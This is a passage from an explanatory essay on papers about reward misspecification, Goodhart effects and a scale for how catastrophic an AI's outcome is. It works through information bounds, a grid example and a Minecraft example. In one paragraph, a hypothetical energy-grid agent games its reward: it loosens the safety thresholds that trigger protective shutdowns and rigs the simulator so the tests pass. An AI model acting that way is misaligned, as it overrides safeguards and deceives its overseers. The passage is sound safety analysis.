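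$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. The number $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be attainable.

The expression in brackets measures what it takes to identify one safe outcome reliably enough. The designer has to do this many times because nobody knows in advance what the agent will be able to do. If only one of a million groups of outcomes will prove attainable, the proxy needs to identify a safe outcome in every group.

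The paper doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe for real systems, but in the simplified case the formula sets an upper limit on the probability of safety. The table assumes that one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Its figures are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the paper.

| Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Information needed for a 50% chance of safety | Highest possible chance of safety with 1 gigabyte |
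|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5 megabytes | No limit below 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 86% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 0.6% |

Whether safety is possible or almost hopeless depends on one number that nobody has measured. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the information required could reach millions or billions of terabytes, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes. This looks too high, because the formula counts the bits required to find *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out.

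The theorem also assumes that the safety of one outcome gives no information about the safety of any other. Grace and Yudkowsky differ on this point, because a learned model of a face works only by generalising from some faces to others. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups, so that the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

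Their example of a failure is more persuasive than the estimate in terabytes. In it, an agent that runs the software for an energy grid is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but it is difficult to forbid all the others in advance. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, however, that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and that systems whose training has ended are not explicitly maximising an objective of this kind.

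### How bad would an unrelated outcome be?

Extremal Goodhart predicts a result no better than a random one, so it matters how bad a random result would be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a scale for this. At one end is the *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, which people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. At the other is the *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, the expected value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. An AI with expected value $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number from 0 to 1, if

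$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

A robot that knocks over a vase makes the outcome slightly worse than the baseline, so its $\eta$ is close to zero. An AI with an $\eta$ of 1 has undone everything that made the baseline better than an unrelated world.

They calculate both ends of the scale for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst, and the designer has not yet specified where either is. A path that ignores people's preferences is worth 0 on average, because it is as likely to pass near the best square as the worst. The baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from starting in a good position, thanks to earlier human effort, and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on making.

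The same grid can show how much value is lost when an AI's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose an AI could move the world at once to a square of its choice and keep it there. By the paper's reward formula, a square 3 steps from the best one is worth 7.9, about the same as the baseline of having no AI. A square 5 steps away is worth 5.6, which is 28% less than the baseline, and one 10 steps away is worth 0.9, which is 88% less. Value falls steadily rather than collapsing at the first mistake because Marklund and colleagues gave the grid a smooth hill of reward around the best square. Yudkowsky would deny that human values are shaped like that.

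Their other example, the building game Minecraft, comes closer to his picture. A player has spent a long time building a city when an AI becomes available to help. Filling the game's billion cells with random blocks would destroy the city and almost certainly wouldn't produce another. It would be equally unlikely to produce the city the player would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that every comparably simple arrangement would be just as empty, because a simple description is too short to specify parks and buildings. They prove that the baseline is better than the orthogonal value on the grid, but they don't estimate where between the two a real AI with slightly wrong goals would end up.
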